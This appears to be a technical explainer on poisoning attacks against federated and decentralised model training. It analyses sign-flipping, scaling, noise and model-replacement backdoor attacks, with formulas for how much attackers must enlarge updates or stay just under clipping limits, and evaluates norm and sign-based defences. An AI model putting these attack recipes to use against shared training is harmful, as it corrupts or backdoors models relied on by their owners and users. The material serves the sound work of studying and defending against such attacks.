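# Sign-Flipping, Scaling and Noise Attacks on Federated Learning, and How Well Norm and Distance Checks Detect Them

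## Training a shared model with participants who cannot be trusted

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stays with its owners. Each participant, such as a phone, hospital or bank, computes an update to the model from its own data and sends only that update to a central server, which combines the updates. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016) named the method in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, with a focus on models that learn from what people type and photograph. By 2019, Google was using it in its Gboard phone keyboard and Apple in the recogniser for "Hey Siri", according to *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Avent, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019).

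The server never sees the participants' data, so it cannot check their work by redoing it. A malicious participant can reverse its contribution, enlarge it or add random noise to it. The defence that needs the least computation is to measure how large each contribution is and how far it lies from the others.

This problem now affects large language models too. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a 72-billion-parameter model that volunteers trained over the internet on about 1.1 trillion tokens of text, with no list of approved members. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) reports a 40-day run in which 330 contributed machines, most of them with consumer graphics cards, trained an 8.6-billion-parameter model. These projects aim to pool computing power from strangers, not to protect privacy. Covenant-72B rewards people for supplying that power, which gives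 some of them a reason to fake the work.

### One round of training

A model is a list of d numbers, its parameters. For a small digit recogniser in McMahan and colleagues' experiments d was 199,210; for Covenant-72B it is 72 billion. Training adjusts these numbers in rounds, and Avent and colleagues break a typical round into five steps:

1. The server picks the participants. Phones usually qualify only while idle, charging and on unmetered wi-fi, and a round takes in perhaps 50 to 5,000 of them out of millions.
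2. The server sends them the current parameters and a training program.
3. Each participant runs the program on its own data and computes an update.
4. The server turns all the updates into a single change, using a formula that researchers call the aggregation rule.
5. The server applies that change to the model and starts again.

A phone application may need 500 to 10,000 such rounds. Open runs change this procedure. In Covenant-72B, a validator chooses which updates count, and every participant then downloads the chosen updates and averages them itself.

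What a participant sends depends on how much work it does in step 3. The gradient is a list of d numbers, one per parameter, that gives how steeply the model's error rises as that parameter grows, so a small step against the gradient lowers the error. In the simplest scheme, each participant sends one gradient, and the server averages them and takes one step. McMahan and colleagues proposed federated averaging (FedAvg), in which each participant takes several steps on its own data before sending its model. The server then averages the models, weighting each by that participant's share of the training examples. If everyone takes one step on their whole dataset, the two schemes produce the same model. With more local steps the models differ, and FedAvg cut the number of rounds by a factor of 10 to 100 in the original experiments. Covenant-72B uses 30 local steps per round.

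In either scheme, an update is the vector a participant sends, with its sign chosen so that it points in the direction the participant wants the model to move. It is either the negative gradient or the locally trained model minus the model it started from. Some papers use the opposite sign and have the server subtract the update, which is equivalent.

### What the attacker controls and knows

Researchers usually assume that the server follows the rules but that some participants may not. The standard term for a participant that may send any vector is Byzantine, after a 1982 allegory by Leslie Lamport, Robert Shostak and Marshall Pease in which generals must agree on a plan although some are traitors. A Byzantine participant need not be malicious. *Differential Privacy and Byzantine Resilience in SGD* (Guerraoui, Gupta and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes forged updates from erroneous ones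 caused by software bugs, lost precision or mislabelled data.

Let n be the number of participants, f the number of Byzantine ones, and b = f/n their share. Researchers disagree about how large b can plausibly be. Attack experiments have commonly set it between 20% and 50%. In *Back to the Drawing Board*, Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2021) argue that an attacker on a real phone network could tamper with the data on at most about 0.1% of devices. They put the limit for taking over the training software at about 0.01%, because the attacker would have to break into each phone's operating system. An open run has no such barrier, but it may have others. For example, each participant in Covenant-72B was expected to provide at least eight Nvidia B200 processors.

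Attackers also differ in what they know. Any selected participant receives the current model and can compute the honest update it would otherwise have sent. *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues, 2017) assumes attackers who also know the aggregation rule, see every honest vector before choosing their own, and work together. This is a sensible assumption for a proof, because a defence that holds against such attackers holds against weaker ones, but it is a strained description of real attackers. *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) points out that an attacker who needs the honest updates must wait for the slowest honest participant before starting its own calculation, and so risks missing the deadline for the round. A common middle assumption lets the attacker see the data and updates of the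 participants it controls, from which it can estimate the rest.

Most published attacks also assume collusion. *XFED* (Mouri, Ridowan and Adnan, 2026) defines a non-collusive attacker as one that shares nothing with other compromised participants or an outside command server while it computes its update. Malware can still give thousands of devices the same goal in advance. Sign-flipping, scaling and noise attacks all work without collusion, because a participant needs only its own honest update. Coordination matters more for subtler attacks that imitate the updates of honest participants.

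### Untargeted attacks, backdoors and poisoned data

An untargeted attack makes the model worse in general, while a backdoor leaves it accurate except on inputs the attacker chose. Avent and colleagues give the example of an image classifier that labels green cars as birds whenever a small mark appears in the picture. Measuring overall accuracy is therefore a poor way to detect a backdoor, and defences against untargeted attacks often fail to stop one.

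An attacker who can alter only a participant's training data, for instance by swapping labels, has to rely on the unmodified training program to turn the bad data into an update. Avent and colleagues treat such data poisoning as a special case of update poisoning, since an attacker who controls the update could send the same vector directly. However, data poisoning cannot reproduce every poisoned update. Shejwalkar and colleagues give the example of max(x, y), whose gradient with respect to x is always 0 or 1, whatever the data, while an attacker who writes the update by hand can set that value to 1,000.

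Sign-flipping, scaling and noise attacks alter the update itself. Attackers usually use them to cause untargeted damage, but they also use scaling to make a backdoor survive averaging.

### Why averaging fails against a single attacker

Blanchard and colleagues proved in 2017 that no weighted average tolerates even one Byzantine participant. Their lemma covers every rule of the form

F = λ₁V₁ + λ₂V₂ + … + λₙVₙ

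where Vᵢ is the vector from participant i and the weights λᵢ are fixed and non-zero. FedAvg has this form. Let U be any vector at all. If participant n sends

Vₙ = (U − λ₁V₁ − … − λₙ₋₁Vₙ₋₁) / λₙ

then the honest terms cancel and F = U. That is the whole proof.

Suppose five participants have equal weights of 1/5 and the model has two parameters. Four honest participants send the updates (4, 3), (2, 5), (4, 5) and (2, 3), which add up to (12, 16) and average (3, 4). The fifth wants to move the model by the opposite amount, (−3, −4), so it must send 5 × (−3, −4) − (12, 16) = (−27, −36). If it only wants to stop the model from learning for a round, it can send (−12, −16), which makes the server's average zero.

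The lemma makes two generous assumptions, that the attacker knows the honest sum exactly and that it takes part in the round. *Achieving Security and Privacy in Federated Learning Systems* (2020) describes a partial substitute for knowing the sum, in which the attacker subtracts its own last contribution from the previous global model and uses the remainder to estimate what the others will send. An attacker who only wants to do damage needs little precision, since any sufficiently large vector will swamp the rest. As for the second assumption, a system that draws 50 phones from a huge population may run many rounds without an attacker. This probably helps explain why plain averaging held up much better in Shejwalkar and colleagues' simulations than the lemma would suggest.

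The other assumption is that the server will accept a vector of any length. In the example, the longest honest update has length 6.4, and the attacker's has length 45. A server that noticed this could set the attacker's weight to zero, but the rule would then no longer be an average with fixed weights. In Covenant-72B, Lidin and colleagues rescaled updates relative to the median length so that no single participant could dominate.

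### Length, distance and angle

The norm of a vector u, written ||u||, is its length, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The honest average above, u = (3, 4), has norm √(9 + 16) = 5. The Euclidean distance between two vectors is the norm of their difference. The first participant's update is v = (4, 3), so u − v = (−1, 1) and the distance between u and v is √2, or about 1.4.

Cosine similarity compares the directions of two vectors and ignores their lengths. It is the dot product, which is the sum of the entry-by-entry products, divided by the product of the two norms. Here u·v = 12 + 12 = 24 and both norms are 5, so the cosine similarity is 24 / (5 × 5) = 0.96. The value is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular vectors and −1 for vectors that point in opposite directions.

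| Vector compared with u = (3, 4) | Norm | Distance from u | Cosine similarity with u |
|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 3), an honest update | 5 | 1.4 | 0.96 |
| (−4, 3), perpendicular to u | 5 | 7.1 | 0 |
| (−3, −4), u reversed | 5 | 10 | −1 |
| (9, 12), u tripled | 15 | 10 | 1 |

Reversing u leaves its norm at 5, so a norm limit alone cannot detect the reversal. A distance check can, because the reversed vector is 10 away from u, but the tripled vector is also 10 away, even though it pushes the model in the right direction.

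One identity ties the three measures together:

||u − v||² = ||u||² + ||v||² − 2(u·v)

For u and v it gives 25 + 25 − 48 = 2, as it should. If both vectors have the same length L, the right-hand side becomes 2L²(1 − cos θ), where θ is the angle between them. When updates have equal length, the distance between them therefore depends only on the angle, so a distance check tests only their direction.

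### Why honest updates differ

Honest participants send different vectors because each usually computes its gradient on a random sample of examples, called a mini-batch. Each participant's update therefore equals the average honest update g plus a random deviation. Let G = ||g||², and let N be the expected squared length of one participant's deviation. The signal-to-noise ratio is r = G/N.

Guerraoui and colleagues use the typical deviation divided by the length of the true gradient, which equals 1/√r. Mathematical guarantees for many robust aggregation rules require this ratio to stay below a limit that depends on n, f and the rule, so r must be large enough. A system that doesn't meet this condition loses the guarantee but may still be hard to attack.

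Batch size is the most direct influence on r. McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei (2018), in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training*, show that for gradients on independently drawn examples N/G equals a quantity they call the noise scale, divided by the batch size. Doubling the batch therefore doubles r. They also found that the noise scale grows as training proceeds, so at a fixed batch size r tends to fall. (For FedAvg, with its several local steps, the relation can only be approximate.)

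Suppose the batch size is a hundredth of the noise scale. Then r = 0.01, and the typical deviation is ten times as long as g. If the deviations are independent, an honest update has expected squared length G + N, and the expected squared distance between two honest updates is 2N. Their cosine similarity is roughly r/(1 + r), here about 0.01, so they are almost perpendicular. Honest updates typically point roughly the same way, as in the five-participant example, only when r is large.

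All this assumes that participants' data are independent and identically distributed (IID), meaning that they are drawn independently from one common distribution. McMahan and colleagues define the non-IID case as one in which the error on one participant's data may be an arbitrarily bad approximation of the error on everyone's. Avent and colleagues list ordinary causes: people slant their handwriting differently, kangaroos appear mainly in photographs from Australia, and two users may label the same input differently. They add that the IID assumption almost never holds when participants collect their own data. Covenant-72B probably comes closer to meeting it, because the organisers assign each participant a portion of a common pool of text. Larger batches average out random sampling variation but not lasting differences between participants, so an honest participant with unusual data can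 still look like an attacker.

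## Flipping, scaling and adding noise

A participant that wants to sabotage training can compute the honest update u and change it before sending. Nearly all such attacks multiply u by a number s, add random noise, or do both. The table shows how each attack changes a plain average when a share b of the participants attack. It assumes that all participants have equal weight and that every honest update equals g, which is never quite true. The vector w holds the global model's current parameters, and e is a vector of d random numbers with mean zero and standard deviation σ.

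| Manipulation | Update the attacker sends | Plain average |
|---|---|---|
| Flip | −u | (1 − 2b)g |
| Flip and enlarge | −su | (1 − b − sb)g |
| Enlarge only | su | (1 − b + sb)g |
| Negate the whole local model | −u − 2w | (1 − 2b)g − 2bw |
| Go uphill at every local step | a, the sum of the uphill steps | (1 − b)g + ba |
| Flip and enlarge some parameters only | −su for those parameters, u for the rest | (1 − b − sb)g for those parameters, g for the rest |
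| Add noise | u + e | g plus noise of length about σ√(bd/n) |
| Replace the update with noise | e | (1 − b)g plus noise of the same length |

### What researchers mean by "sign flipping"

The name "sign-flipping" covers at least four of these manipulations. *Robust Federated Learning under Adversarial Attacks via Loss-Based Client Clustering* (Kritharakis, Jakovetic and colleagues, 2025) uses it for the simplest one, in which the attacker inverts the sign of every element without changing the vector's length. In *RSA* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2018), the attacker flips and enlarges its honest message by multiplying it by −4. The message is a gradient in the standard methods the paper compares, but a whole local model in the method it proposes.

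*Abnormal Client Behavior Detection in Federated Learning* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2019) and *FedSV* (Otmani, El-Azouzi and Labatut, 2025) negate the local model's weights rather than its update. If w is the old global model and u is the client's update, the attacker sends −w − u instead of w + u, and a server that subtracts w to recover the update gets −2w − u. With a share b of attackers and an average honest update g, the new global model is (1 − 2b)(w + g), which is the honest result shrunk towards zero. With 30% attackers, as in Li, Cheng and colleagues, each round multiplies the honest result by 0.4.

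Otmani and colleagues point out that this attack leaves the magnitude of the weights unchanged, so some defences have trouble detecting it. But it can make the update much larger. If w has length 100 and the honest update has length 1, the attacker's update has length about 200.

*An Experimental Study of Byzantine-Robust Aggregation Schemes in Federated Learning* (Li, Ngai and Voigt, 2023) uses the term "sign-flipping" for two attacks. When participants send one gradient per round, the attacker sends the negative gradient. Under FedAvg, the attacker takes every local step in the direction that increases the error.

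An attacker that takes every training step uphill can send a much larger update than one that flips the sign of its honest update, because each uphill step starts from a worse model than the last. For example, a model with one parameter w and an error of w²/2 has a gradient of w. Starting from w = 1 with a step size of 0.1, fifty honest steps bring w down to 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.005. This is an update of roughly −1, which becomes +1 when flipped. Fifty uphill steps bring w to 1.1⁵⁰, or about 117, an update of +116. The growth may be less steep in real networks, but climbing at every step generally does more than reverse the honest update.

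Li, Ngai and Voigt's results fit this. Their experiments used 5 attackers among 20 participants, 50 local steps under FedAvg, and two standard ten-class image datasets, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs). The figures below are for plain averaging with IID data.

| Images and training method | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy under "sign flipping" |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, one gradient per round | 97.13% | 95.19% |
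| MNIST, FedAvg | 98.13% | 11.35% |
| CIFAR-10, one gradient per round | 82.35% | 57.62% |
| CIFAR-10, FedAvg | 80.19% | 10.00% |

With ten classes, random guessing gives about 10% accuracy. The negative gradient slowed or impaired learning, while the uphill version destroyed it. Both attacks go by the same name, so someone who read only the name would think the results conflict.

### When flipping reverses training

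Suppose that n − f honest participants send g and f attackers send −sg. The average is

[(n − f)g − fsg] / n = (1 − b − sb)g

The factor in front of g is the fraction of normal progress that survives. It reaches zero when

s = (1 − b)/b

and beyond this break-even multiplier the model moves backwards. The break-even value is 99 when 1% of participants attack, 9 at 10%, 4 at 20%, 3 at 25% and 1 at 50%. Below it, the attack only slows training. With b = 25% and s = 2, for example, the factor is 1 − 0.25 − 0.5 = 0.25, so the model makes a quarter of its normal progress.

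Li, Xu and colleagues tested a case that falls exactly at break-even. They trained a simple digit classifier with 20 participants, of whom first 4 and then 8 multiplied their gradients by −4. With 4 attackers, b is 20% and the factor is 1 − 0.2 − 0.8 = 0. With 8, it is 1 − 0.4 − 1.6 = −1, so the average is as long as an honest one but points the opposite way. Plain averaging failed in both cases. With 4 attackers, the model had no average direction and followed the random deviations that remained, while with 8 it moved steadily towards higher error.

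Those deviations are also larger than usual, because an attacker that enlarges its update enlarges the sampling error in it too. If the deviations are independent, their expected squared length in the average is

(1 − b + s²b)N / n

instead of N/n. At b = 20% and s = 4 the bracket equals 4, so the random part of the average is twice as long as in honest training.

Li, Ngai and Voigt test the break-even formula more directly. They derive the same threshold for inner product manipulation, a related attack in which attackers send a negative multiple of the honest average. With 5 attackers among 20 clients, the threshold is 3, and they tried multiples of 0.5 and 100. At 0.5, the average keeps 62.5% of its length, and accuracy on MNIST with one gradient per round fell by about one point, to 96.16%. At 100, the attack multiplies the average by −24.25, and accuracy fell to 10.32%.

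The formula fits less well when attackers' data pull in a different direction from everyone else's. Kritharakis and colleagues had 5 of 10 participants flip the signs of their updates, without scaling them up, starting in round 15 of 50. The formula predicts an average update of zero, so the model should stop improving. Instead, accuracy under plain averaging was 9.77% on MNIST, against 98.43% without the attack, and 1.94% on CIFAR-10, against 67.31%.

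Random guessing among ten classes would score about 10%, so a model that scores well below that has learned to avoid the right answers. The likely reason is that each attacker negates an update computed on its own data, so the server lowers the error on honest participants' data while raising it on the attackers' data. The usual error measure for classifiers cannot fall below zero but can rise without limit, so the attackers' effect can eventually outweigh that of the honest participants. This may also explain why negative gradients cut the accuracy of Li, Ngai and Voigt's CIFAR-10 model by 25 points, when by the formula they should only have halved its progress.

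### Enlarging without flipping

An attacker can do damage by scaling up its update without changing the direction. Suppose every participant computes the same update g, and one in ten multiplies it by 100 before sending it. The average becomes (0.9 + 10)g = 10.9g, so the server takes a step 10.9 times as long as it should be. This has the same effect as multiplying the learning rate, the factor that sets the size of each step, by 10.9.

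The effect of the attack depends on the original step size. If the error is w²/2, a step size η multiplies w by 1 − η each round, so training converges only if η is between 0 and 2. If η was 0.1, the attack raises it to 1.09 and each round multiplies w by −0.09, so the model reaches the minimum faster than it would without the attack. If η was 0.5, the attack raises it to 5.45 and each round multiplies w by −4.45, so the model jumps across the minimum and lands further away each time.

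Li, Ngai and Voigt describe this overshooting as a weakness of a defence that groups updates by cosine similarity alone, which ignores their length.

### Scaling to carry a backdoor

Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues (2018), in *How To Backdoor Federated Learning*, worked out how far an attacker must scale an update for a backdoor to survive averaging. They call the method model replacement. The attacker trains a model X that does its normal job well and also contains the backdoor. If the server gives each update a weight q, the attacker sends

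(X − w) / q

The server multiplies this by q and adds it to w, which gives X plus the honest participants' contributions. Near the end of training the honest updates largely cancel, so the new global model is close to X. This is the single-attacker argument from Blanchard and colleagues' lemma, except that the attacker expects the honest updates to be small and so doesn't subtract them.

The multiplier was 100 in both main tasks, where the server's settings gave each update a weight of about 1/100. In the first task, 100 participants trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10, with 10 taking part in each round. In the second, a word predictor learned from the posts of 83,293 Reddit users, with 100 users taking part in each round. A single attacker taking part in a single round immediately raised accuracy on the backdoor task to almost 100%, without affecting accuracy on the main task. The backdoor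 then faded gradually as honest participants continued training. Backdoors planted early in training faded quickly, while those planted near convergence tended to last.

Here a multiplier of 100 did no visible harm to the model, although in the earlier example it produced a step 10.9 times too long, because the update's weight was different. At a weight of 1/100, an update enlarged 100 times moves the model by exactly one ordinary local update, while at 1/10 it moves the model by ten. The product of multiplier and weight determines the effect, so a server cannot estimate the damage from the multiplier alone.

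The attacker doesn't need to know the weight exactly. Bagdasaryan and colleagues found high backdoor accuracy with multipliers below 100, and larger ones did not break the word predictor. They suggest that an attacker who doesn't know the weight could raise the multiplier each round and watch how well the backdoor works. If the server rejects updates longer than some length S, the attacker can train X first and then scale up the difference only until its length reaches S.

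Later papers rate the method less highly. *Curse or Redemption?* (2021) reports that multiplying backdoored weights by 5 or 10 made the backdoor only slightly more successful and lowered the model's accuracy. This may not conflict with the result from Bagdasaryan and colleagues, who enlarged the difference between the new model and the old one, whereas multiplying the weights themselves would also inflate everything the model had already learned. *Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning Using PPA and MiniMax Game Theory* (2026) says that model replacement can be highly effective but is less realistic in practical systems.

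### Why noise is a weak attack

A noise vector with standard deviation σ in each of its d parameters has a length of about σ√d, because its squared length is a sum of d squares that average σ². With a million parameters and a standard deviation of 0.01, the length is about 10, which may be far longer than an honest update. But the noise vectors of different attackers point in unrelated directions and mostly cancel. Ten of them add up to a vector of length 10 × √10, or about 32, and a server averaging over 100 participants reduces that to about 0.32. If the ten attackers had all sent the same vector of length 10, the average would have moved by 1.

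Honest participants' sampling errors go through the same averaging, which gives a natural yardstick. They leave random error with an expected squared length of N/n in the average. If each attacker adds noise of squared length M, the total becomes

(N + bM) / n

To double the random error, attackers therefore need M = N/b. If 10% of participants attack, each must send noise about 3.2 times as long as a typical honest deviation, and this only has the same effect as halving everyone's batch size. The harm also builds up slowly, because over T rounds independent noise grows in proportion to √T, while steady progress in one direction grows in proportion to T.

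An attacker can further reduce the average strength of its noise by adding it only in some rounds. *Communication-Efficient Byzantine-Robust Federated Conformal Prediction via Partial Sharing* (Lari, Arablouei and Werner, 2026) analyses a model in which each malicious participant adds zero-mean Gaussian noise with a fixed probability p in every round, so the noise has an expected squared length of pσ²d. It also shows that if participants send only a random subset of their parameters each round, this expected squared length shrinks in proportion to the size of the subset. Sending fewer parameters also slows honest learning.

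Several experiments in which noise looks devastating used noise whose mean is not zero. Li, Ngai and Voigt set both the mean and the variance to 0.1, and their models ended up no more accurate than guessing. With 5 attackers among 20 clients, this noise shifts every parameter by 0.025 per round in the same direction, plus a random part with a standard deviation of about 0.035. Unless honest training corrects them, after 100 rounds of FedAvg the shift adds up to 2.5, while the standard deviation of the random part grows to only about 0.35. Most of the damage in such a run therefore comes from a constant vector that all the attackers share.

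Kritharakis and colleagues used noise with a mean of 0.25 and a variance of 1, with half the participants attacking, and accuracy on MNIST under plain averaging was 11.68%. The random part of the noise alone has a standard deviation of 0.22 per parameter per round after averaging. That is large compared with the weights of most neural networks, so the noise would probably do serious harm even with a mean of zero.

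### The enormous attacks of 2018

Large enough noise can ruin a plain average. In *Generalized Byzantine-tolerant SGD*, Xie, Koyejo and Gupta (2018) trained a small digit classifier with 20 participants and replaced six of the gradients with Gaussian noise of standard deviation 200. After averaging, the noise still had a standard deviation of 24 per parameter. With a learning rate of 0.1, it shifted each parameter at random by about 2.4 in each round. Plain averaging failed, but every robust rule they tried stayed close to the result without attackers. Li, Xu and colleagues used noise with a standard deviation of 10,000. Their classifier has 7,840 weights, one for each combination of 784 pixels and ten digits, so each attacker sent a vector with a norm of about 885,000.

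In Xie, Koyejo and Gupta's other main test, the attackers knew every honest gradient. The same 6 participants each sent the negated sum of the 14 honest gradients, multiplied by 10²⁰. If the honest gradients are equal, this is the same as flipping with s = 1.4 × 10²¹. Any s above 2.33 would have reversed the average.

The coordinate-wise median, which takes the middle of the values received for each parameter, withstood the noise but surprisingly converged to a bad solution here. *Phocas* (Xie, Koyejo and Gupta, 2018), a follow-up with the same two attacks, found the same for the trimmed mean, which averages the values left after dropping the highest and lowest.

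The median depends on which side of the honest values the attackers fall, not on how extreme their values are. Random noise puts about three of the six attackers on each side, so the median barely moves. The negated sum puts all six on the same side for each parameter, always opposite to the honest trend. If they fall below the 14 honest values, the median of all 20 lies between the fourth- and fifth-smallest honest values instead of between the seventh and eighth. When honest gradients vary a lot, that shift can outweigh the trend. Trimming has the same flaw, because it removes attackers at one end and honest participants at the other. A rule that found the median and then averaged the 14 values nearest to it performed as if there had been no attack.

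Xie and colleagues also corrupted individual numbers instead of whole updates. In one test, they flipped four bits, including the sign bit, in one of the 20 values received for each of the first 1,000 parameters. In the usual 32-bit format, this multiplies a typical gradient entry by roughly −2⁶⁴, or −1.8 × 10¹⁹. In another test, which they call the gambler attack, they divided the parameters among 20 servers and multiplied each value one server received by −10²⁰ with a probability of 0.05%. About 1% of that server's parameters then have at least one corrupted value per round. The corrupted values may be spread over many participants' updates, so a rule that selects whole trustworthy updates may find none.

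A very long vector can be harmless, though. Li, Xu and colleagues also tried an attack in which every element of the malicious message is 100. Plain averaging withstood it, which they attribute to the structure of their classifier. The classifier computes a score for each digit and compares the scores. Adding the same amount to every weight raises all ten scores equally, so the result of the comparison doesn't change.

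### Multipliers since then

Researchers have since moved from absurdly large multipliers to none at all, and have raised the share of attackers to compensate.

| Work | Attack | Multiplier s | Share of attackers | Effect on a plain average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xie and colleagues, 2018 | Negated sum of honest gradients, enlarged | 1.4 × 10²¹ | 30% | −4.2 × 10²⁰ g |
| Li, Xu and colleagues, 2018 | Flip and enlarge | 4 | 20% and 40% | 0 and −g |
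| Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2019 | Negate the whole model | 1 | 30% | Model shrinks to 0.4 of its size |
| Li, Ngai and Voigt, 2023 | Negative gradient | 1 | 25% | 0.5g |
| Kritharakis and colleagues, 2025 | Flip | 1 | 50% | 0 |
| Otmani and colleagues, 2025 | Negate the whole model | 1 | 20% to 50% | Model shrinks to between 0.6 of its size and 0 |

Tests against the early attacks mainly show that a rule survives values no honest participant would send. A plain flip is a harder test because it leaves the length of the update unchanged. By the formula, however, it cannot halt even a plain average until half the participants flip their updates, and hardly any real attacker could arrange that. Shejwalkar and colleagues consider 0.1% of participants a practical ceiling for tampering with data on phones. At that share the break-even multiplier is 999, so a lone attacker in a round of 1,000 phones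 would have to send an update about a thousand times as long as everyone else's, which the server has no reason to accept.

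## Limits on the size of an update

A server can discard an oversized update, shorten it, rescale every update to the same length, or ignore length and count only the signs of the coordinates. All four methods need little computation, since computing the norm of an update with d coordinates takes only about d multiplications. They weaken attacks that depend on sending long vectors, but do much less against vectors of ordinary length that point in the wrong direction.

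### Rejecting long updates

The simplest rule sets a limit M and rejects every update with a larger norm. Sun, Kairouz and colleagues (2019) point out in *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?* that an attacker who knows M can keep the norm of its update just within the limit. Against that attacker, rejecting updates above the limit protects no better than scaling them down to norm M, and the server also loses any honest update that exceeds M.

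The server can instead discard the longest updates. Norm filtering, described in *Byzantine Fault Tolerant Distributed Linear Regression* (2019), drops the f longest gradients in each round and adds up the rest. *Byzantine Fault-Tolerant Distributed Machine Learning using D-SGD and Norm-Based Comparative Gradient Elimination* (Gupta, Liu and Vaidya, 2020) applies the same idea to neural networks. If a malicious gradient passes this filter, the server must have discarded an honest one that was at least as long, so no malicious gradient that passes can be longer than the longest honest one.

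Gupta and colleagues proved that training comes close to the best model if f/n is below λ/(2λ + μ), where λ and μ are lower and upper bounds on the curvature of the error function. This limit is at most a third, since λ cannot exceed μ, and it falls to one twelfth when μ is ten times λ. The proof also assumes that the error function has a single minimum, which is generally not true for neural networks.

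In their experiments, 8 of 40 participants reversed their gradients without changing the norm while training a digit recogniser. The filter did about as well as the trimmed mean, although it could not single out the reversed gradients because their norms were ordinary. Much of this result is probably explained by the fact that even a plain average keeps 60% of its normal progress when 20% of participants flip. In a companion test with mislabelled data, the filter took 0.57 seconds per round, against 0.90 to 2.47 seconds for four other rules.

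An attacker can also exploit the ranking by making the malicious updates slightly shorter than the honest ones. The server then discards 8 honest updates and keeps all 8 malicious ones, so the attackers' share rises from 8 in 40 to 8 in 32.

### Clipping and rescaling

Norm clipping keeps every update but shortens those above a limit C:

clip(u) = u × min(1, C/||u||)

In the earlier example with five participants, the attacker sent (−27, −36), which has norm 45, to reverse an honest average of (3, 4). With C = 6.5, clipping leaves the four honest updates unchanged and shrinks the attacker's to (−3.9, −5.2). The server's average is then (1.62, 2.16), which points in the same direction as the honest average and is a little over half as long.

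*A Survey on Fault-tolerance in Distributed Optimization and Machine Learning* (2021) describes a way to combine clipping with ranking. This variant of norm filtering shrinks the f longest gradients to the length of the longest remaining one instead of dropping them.

Rescaling gives every update the same length, so it lengthens short updates as well as shortening long ones. This prevents participants from gaining influence by sending a long vector. However, when the model already fits a participant's data well, rescaling also lengthens that participant's short update and amplifies the random error in it.

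Both rules reduce an enlarged honest update to an ordinary one, and an enlarged, sign-flipped update to a plain sign flip. They also remove most of the effect of noise. Noise cut to the length of a typical honest update adds about as much random error as an honest participant's own deviation, so the round mainly loses one useful update. However, noise with a non-zero mean can still shift the model by up to bC per round in the same direction.

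A plain flip passes all these rules unchanged, because −u has the same norm as u. Li, Cheng and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Detect Malicious Clients for Robust Federated Learning*, gave this as the reason sign flipping can defeat hard thresholds such as the one Sun and colleagues studied. This explanation applies only when the attacker negates its finished update. The uphill and whole-model versions of sign flipping usually produce much longer updates, which a norm limit rejects or scales down. Detecting a plain flip requires information about direction, which rules such as SignGuard and centred clipping add.

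### How much harm clipping leaves possible

Suppose the attackers know the direction of the honest average g. The most harmful vector that clipping allows them has length C and points directly against g. If C is high enough to leave honest updates alone, the server's average moves along g by

(1 − b)||g|| − bC

and training goes backwards when

C/||g|| > (1 − b)/b

The right-hand side is the break-even multiplier for flipped updates, and C/||g|| takes the place of s.

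The server would therefore like C to be close to ||g||, but the typical norm of an honest update is √(G + N), which equals ||g|| × √(1 + 1/r). At r = 0.04 this is √26, or about 5.1 times ||g||. If the server clips at the median norm, C/||g|| is also about 5.1. Attackers who make up 20% of participants can reverse training whenever this ratio is above 4. Here the average update becomes (0.8 − 0.2 × 5.1)g, or −0.22g.

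Lowering C further, below the typical norm, doesn't help because clipping then shortens the honest updates too, and their component along g shrinks in the same proportion as the attackers' vectors. Rescaling has the same problem. The share of informed attackers needed to reverse training is at most about 1/(1 + √(1 + 1/r)), and the server can raise this limit only by raising r, for instance with larger batches.

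| Signal-to-noise ratio r | Typical honest norm, in multiples of the length of g | Share of informed attackers that reverses training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4 | 41% |
| 0.25 | 2.2 | 31% |
| 0.04 | 5.1 | 16% |
| 0.01 | 10 | 9% |
| 0.0001 | 100 | 1% |

An attacker that flips only its own noisy update does far less harm. At r = 0.04 its vector is also about 5.1 times as long as g, but on average only a component of length ||g|| points against g. The rest is random deviation, which mostly cancels across participants. If 20% of participants are such attackers, training keeps 60% of its normal progress, and the attackers cannot reverse it until they outnumber the honest participants. Knowing the direction of g therefore makes each attacker about five times as harmful.

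Colluding attackers can estimate that direction by averaging the honest updates they would otherwise have sent. If their data come from the same distribution as everyone else's, the average of f such updates has a cosine similarity with g of about

√(fr / (1 + fr))

At r = 0.04, this is 0.53 for 10 attackers and 0.78 for 40. When the server clips at the median, attackers who make up 20% of participants need about 0.78 (4 divided by 5.1) to stop training. Forty attackers among 200 participants can therefore barely stop it, while 10 among 50 cannot. Attackers may get a better estimate from changes in the global model over previous rounds.

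### Keeping only the signs

Bernstein, Zhao and colleagues (2018), in *signSGD with Majority Vote is Communication Efficient And Fault Tolerant*, have each participant send only the sign of each entry of its gradient, not its size. The server takes the majority sign for each parameter, and the parameter moves by a fixed step in that direction. Each entry takes one bit instead of 32, which cuts communication by a factor of 32. Each participant also gets exactly one vote per parameter, so multiplying an update by 10²⁰ has no effect.

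Bernstein and colleagues proved that training converges with any share of attackers below 50%, provided the attackers are "blind". A blind attacker may multiply each entry of its gradient by any number, but must choose the numbers before it sees the gradient. Such attackers can flip signs, randomise them or scale the gradient. The error bound contains a factor of 1/(1 − 2b), where b is the attackers' share, so it loosens as b approaches one half. In a test with seven machines training an image classifier on ImageNet, a large photograph collection, the model still learned when three machines inverted their signs, though the researchers had to lower the learning rate to keep training stable.

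Mengoli, Moll and colleagues (2025), in *On the Byzantine Fault Tolerance of signSGD with Majority Vote*, dropped the blindness assumption. Their attackers know the true gradient and always vote against its sign. If an honest participant gets a sign right with probability p, the expected share of correct votes is (1 − b)p. This exceeds one half only if

b < 1 − 1/(2p)

The limit is 50% when honest participants are always right (p = 1), but only 17% at p = 0.6. If the signal and Gaussian sampling error are spread evenly over the parameters, r = 0.04 gives p ≈ 0.58 and a limit of about 14%, slightly worse than the 16% for clipping.

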